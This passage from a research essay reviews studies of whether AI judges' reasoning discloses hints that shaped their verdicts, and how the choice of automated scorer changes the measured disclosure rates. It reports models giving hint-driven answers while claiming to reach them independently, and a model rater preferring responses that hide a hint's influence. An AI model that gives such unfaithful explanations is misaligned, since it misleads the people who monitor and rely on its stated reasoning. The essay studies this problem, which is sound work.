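Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each reasoning step by how much it changed the chance of reaching the same final answer:

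importance = Pr(same answer | text up to and including the step) − Pr(same answer | text before the step)

They estimated these probabilities by finishing the reasoning 50 times from each point, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 points. In one experiment, Qwen3 1.7B judged 100 personal disputes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, with or without a hint that the author wasn't. The hint raised agreement that the author wasn't in the wrong from 37% to 95%, and lowered the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%.

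In most of the hinted responses, then, the answer was close to settled before the model wrote anything, and mentioning the hint didn't change it. The mention could still be an accurate disclosure. Whether an explanation names the cause of a verdict is a separate question from whether writing the explanation helped produce the verdict.

These results seem to conflict with the gradual build-up in *Thought Branches*, possibly because the two experiments removed different things. Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt, where it could determine the answer at every point. *Thought Branches* removed the hint, so it could influence the answer only through the written reasoning, and that influence accumulated as the text grew. The models and questions also differed, and both experiments were small. A judge's comment normally stays in the prompt throughout, as the hint did in Du and colleagues'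 experiment.

### Two scorers, two scores

The disclosure rate also depends heavily on who decides whether each explanation discloses the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 10,276 cases and found disclosure in 69.7% of them. Young also scored the same cases with a two-stage procedure, which found disclosure in 82.6%. A program first searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three other models then assessed whatever the search had missed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) breaks the difference down by hint.

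| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Tag in the question's data | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Automated grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the two methods disagreed on 885 of 2,034 cases. In 883 of them, the two-stage procedure found disclosure and Sonnet didn't. In a typical example, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as disclosure because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet doesn't because the model presents the conclusion as its own.

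Young considers both readings defensible, but they aren't equally good measures of disclosure. The experiment had already shown that the model answered differently without the hint, so its claim of independence, "I also arrive at B", is probably false. Counting it as disclosure rewards the model for mentioning the hint while denying its influence. But Sonnet could be too generous in other cases, such as when it accepted a vague phrase about the "expected format" as a reference to the data tag.

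The choice of scorer also changes comparisons between models. Qwen 3.5 27B ranks first of 12 under the two-stage procedure and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo 3.1 32B moves from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Gema and colleagues' main comparisons did hold when they rescored their data with a second model, although the second scorer gave higher disclosure rates for every model they tested.

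The choice of scorer matters more when a judge is told not to mention the comment, because the instruction changes the wording of its explanations. If the judge obeys, a phrase search for "the comment" will show a large drop. A scorer that counts only explanations crediting the comment with influencing the verdict may show a smaller drop, if many of the lost mentions were only in passing. Researchers should report both rates.

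Scoring errors can also hide a real change. Zaman and Srivastava compared their scorer, GPT-OSS-20B, with their own labels on 100 cases, and it agreed with them 80% of the time. But its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%, which implies that it found 5 of 16 real disclosures and wrongly reported 9 others. A scorer that always answered "no disclosure" would have been right 84% of the time. However, when they repeated the first two tests on cases where the reasoning contained no hint-related words, the results barely changed.

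If *d* is the true disclosure rate, *s* the share of real disclosures that the scorer finds and *f* the share of silent explanations that it wrongly counts as disclosures, then

measured rate = *s* × *d* + *f* × (1 − *d*)

With that scorer's error rates (*s* = 5/16 and *f* = 9/84), the hypothetical fall from 40% to 2% would appear as a fall from 19% to 11%, so the instruction would seem much less effective than it was.

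### Judging the judge's explanation

Asking a model judge whether another model judge's explanation is faithful is somewhat circular, because the scorer has the same weaknesses as the judge it is scoring, including a readiness to accept a plausible account. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same hinted answer, where one admitted the hint's influence and the other didn't. GPT-4o was asked to reward responses that followed the user's instructions, and in 63–71% of cases, excluding ties, it preferred the one that concealed the influence. This suggests that models favor a tidy rationale over an admission, though it didn't test GPT-4o as a disclosure scorer.

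A better reader wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because the text may not contain the answer. Du and colleagues asked models to identify the consequential steps in mathematical reasoning. The best prompted model scored far below the ceiling set by noise in the data. Training helped a good deal on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but only a little on reasoning that ended in a right one. In one trace, the model wondered whether it had made an error in two sentences that looked almost interchangeable. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

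A researcher can avoid much of the circularity by giving the scorer less to decide. Reruns with and without the comment establish whether it influenced the verdict, without relying on a model's opinion. The scorer then only has to decide whether the judge credits the comment in its text. Gema and colleagues split the work similarly. The model that scored the reasoning didn't see the final answer, and the model that scored the answer didn't see the reasoning. For a judge, the scorer would need to know what the comment said, but not whether the prompt told the judge not to mention it.

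People still have to check the scorer. For *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 100 responses on a four-point scale, from clearly disclosed to clearly not, and compared eight models against those labels. The middle of such a scale is useful for rationales like "14 March isn't in the document, and the comment agrees". In the crossed experiment, the human sample should include explanations written with and without the order not to mention the comment, since a scorer that is accurate on open acknowledgments may do much worse on the hints and paraphrases that remain when a judge is trying to comply.
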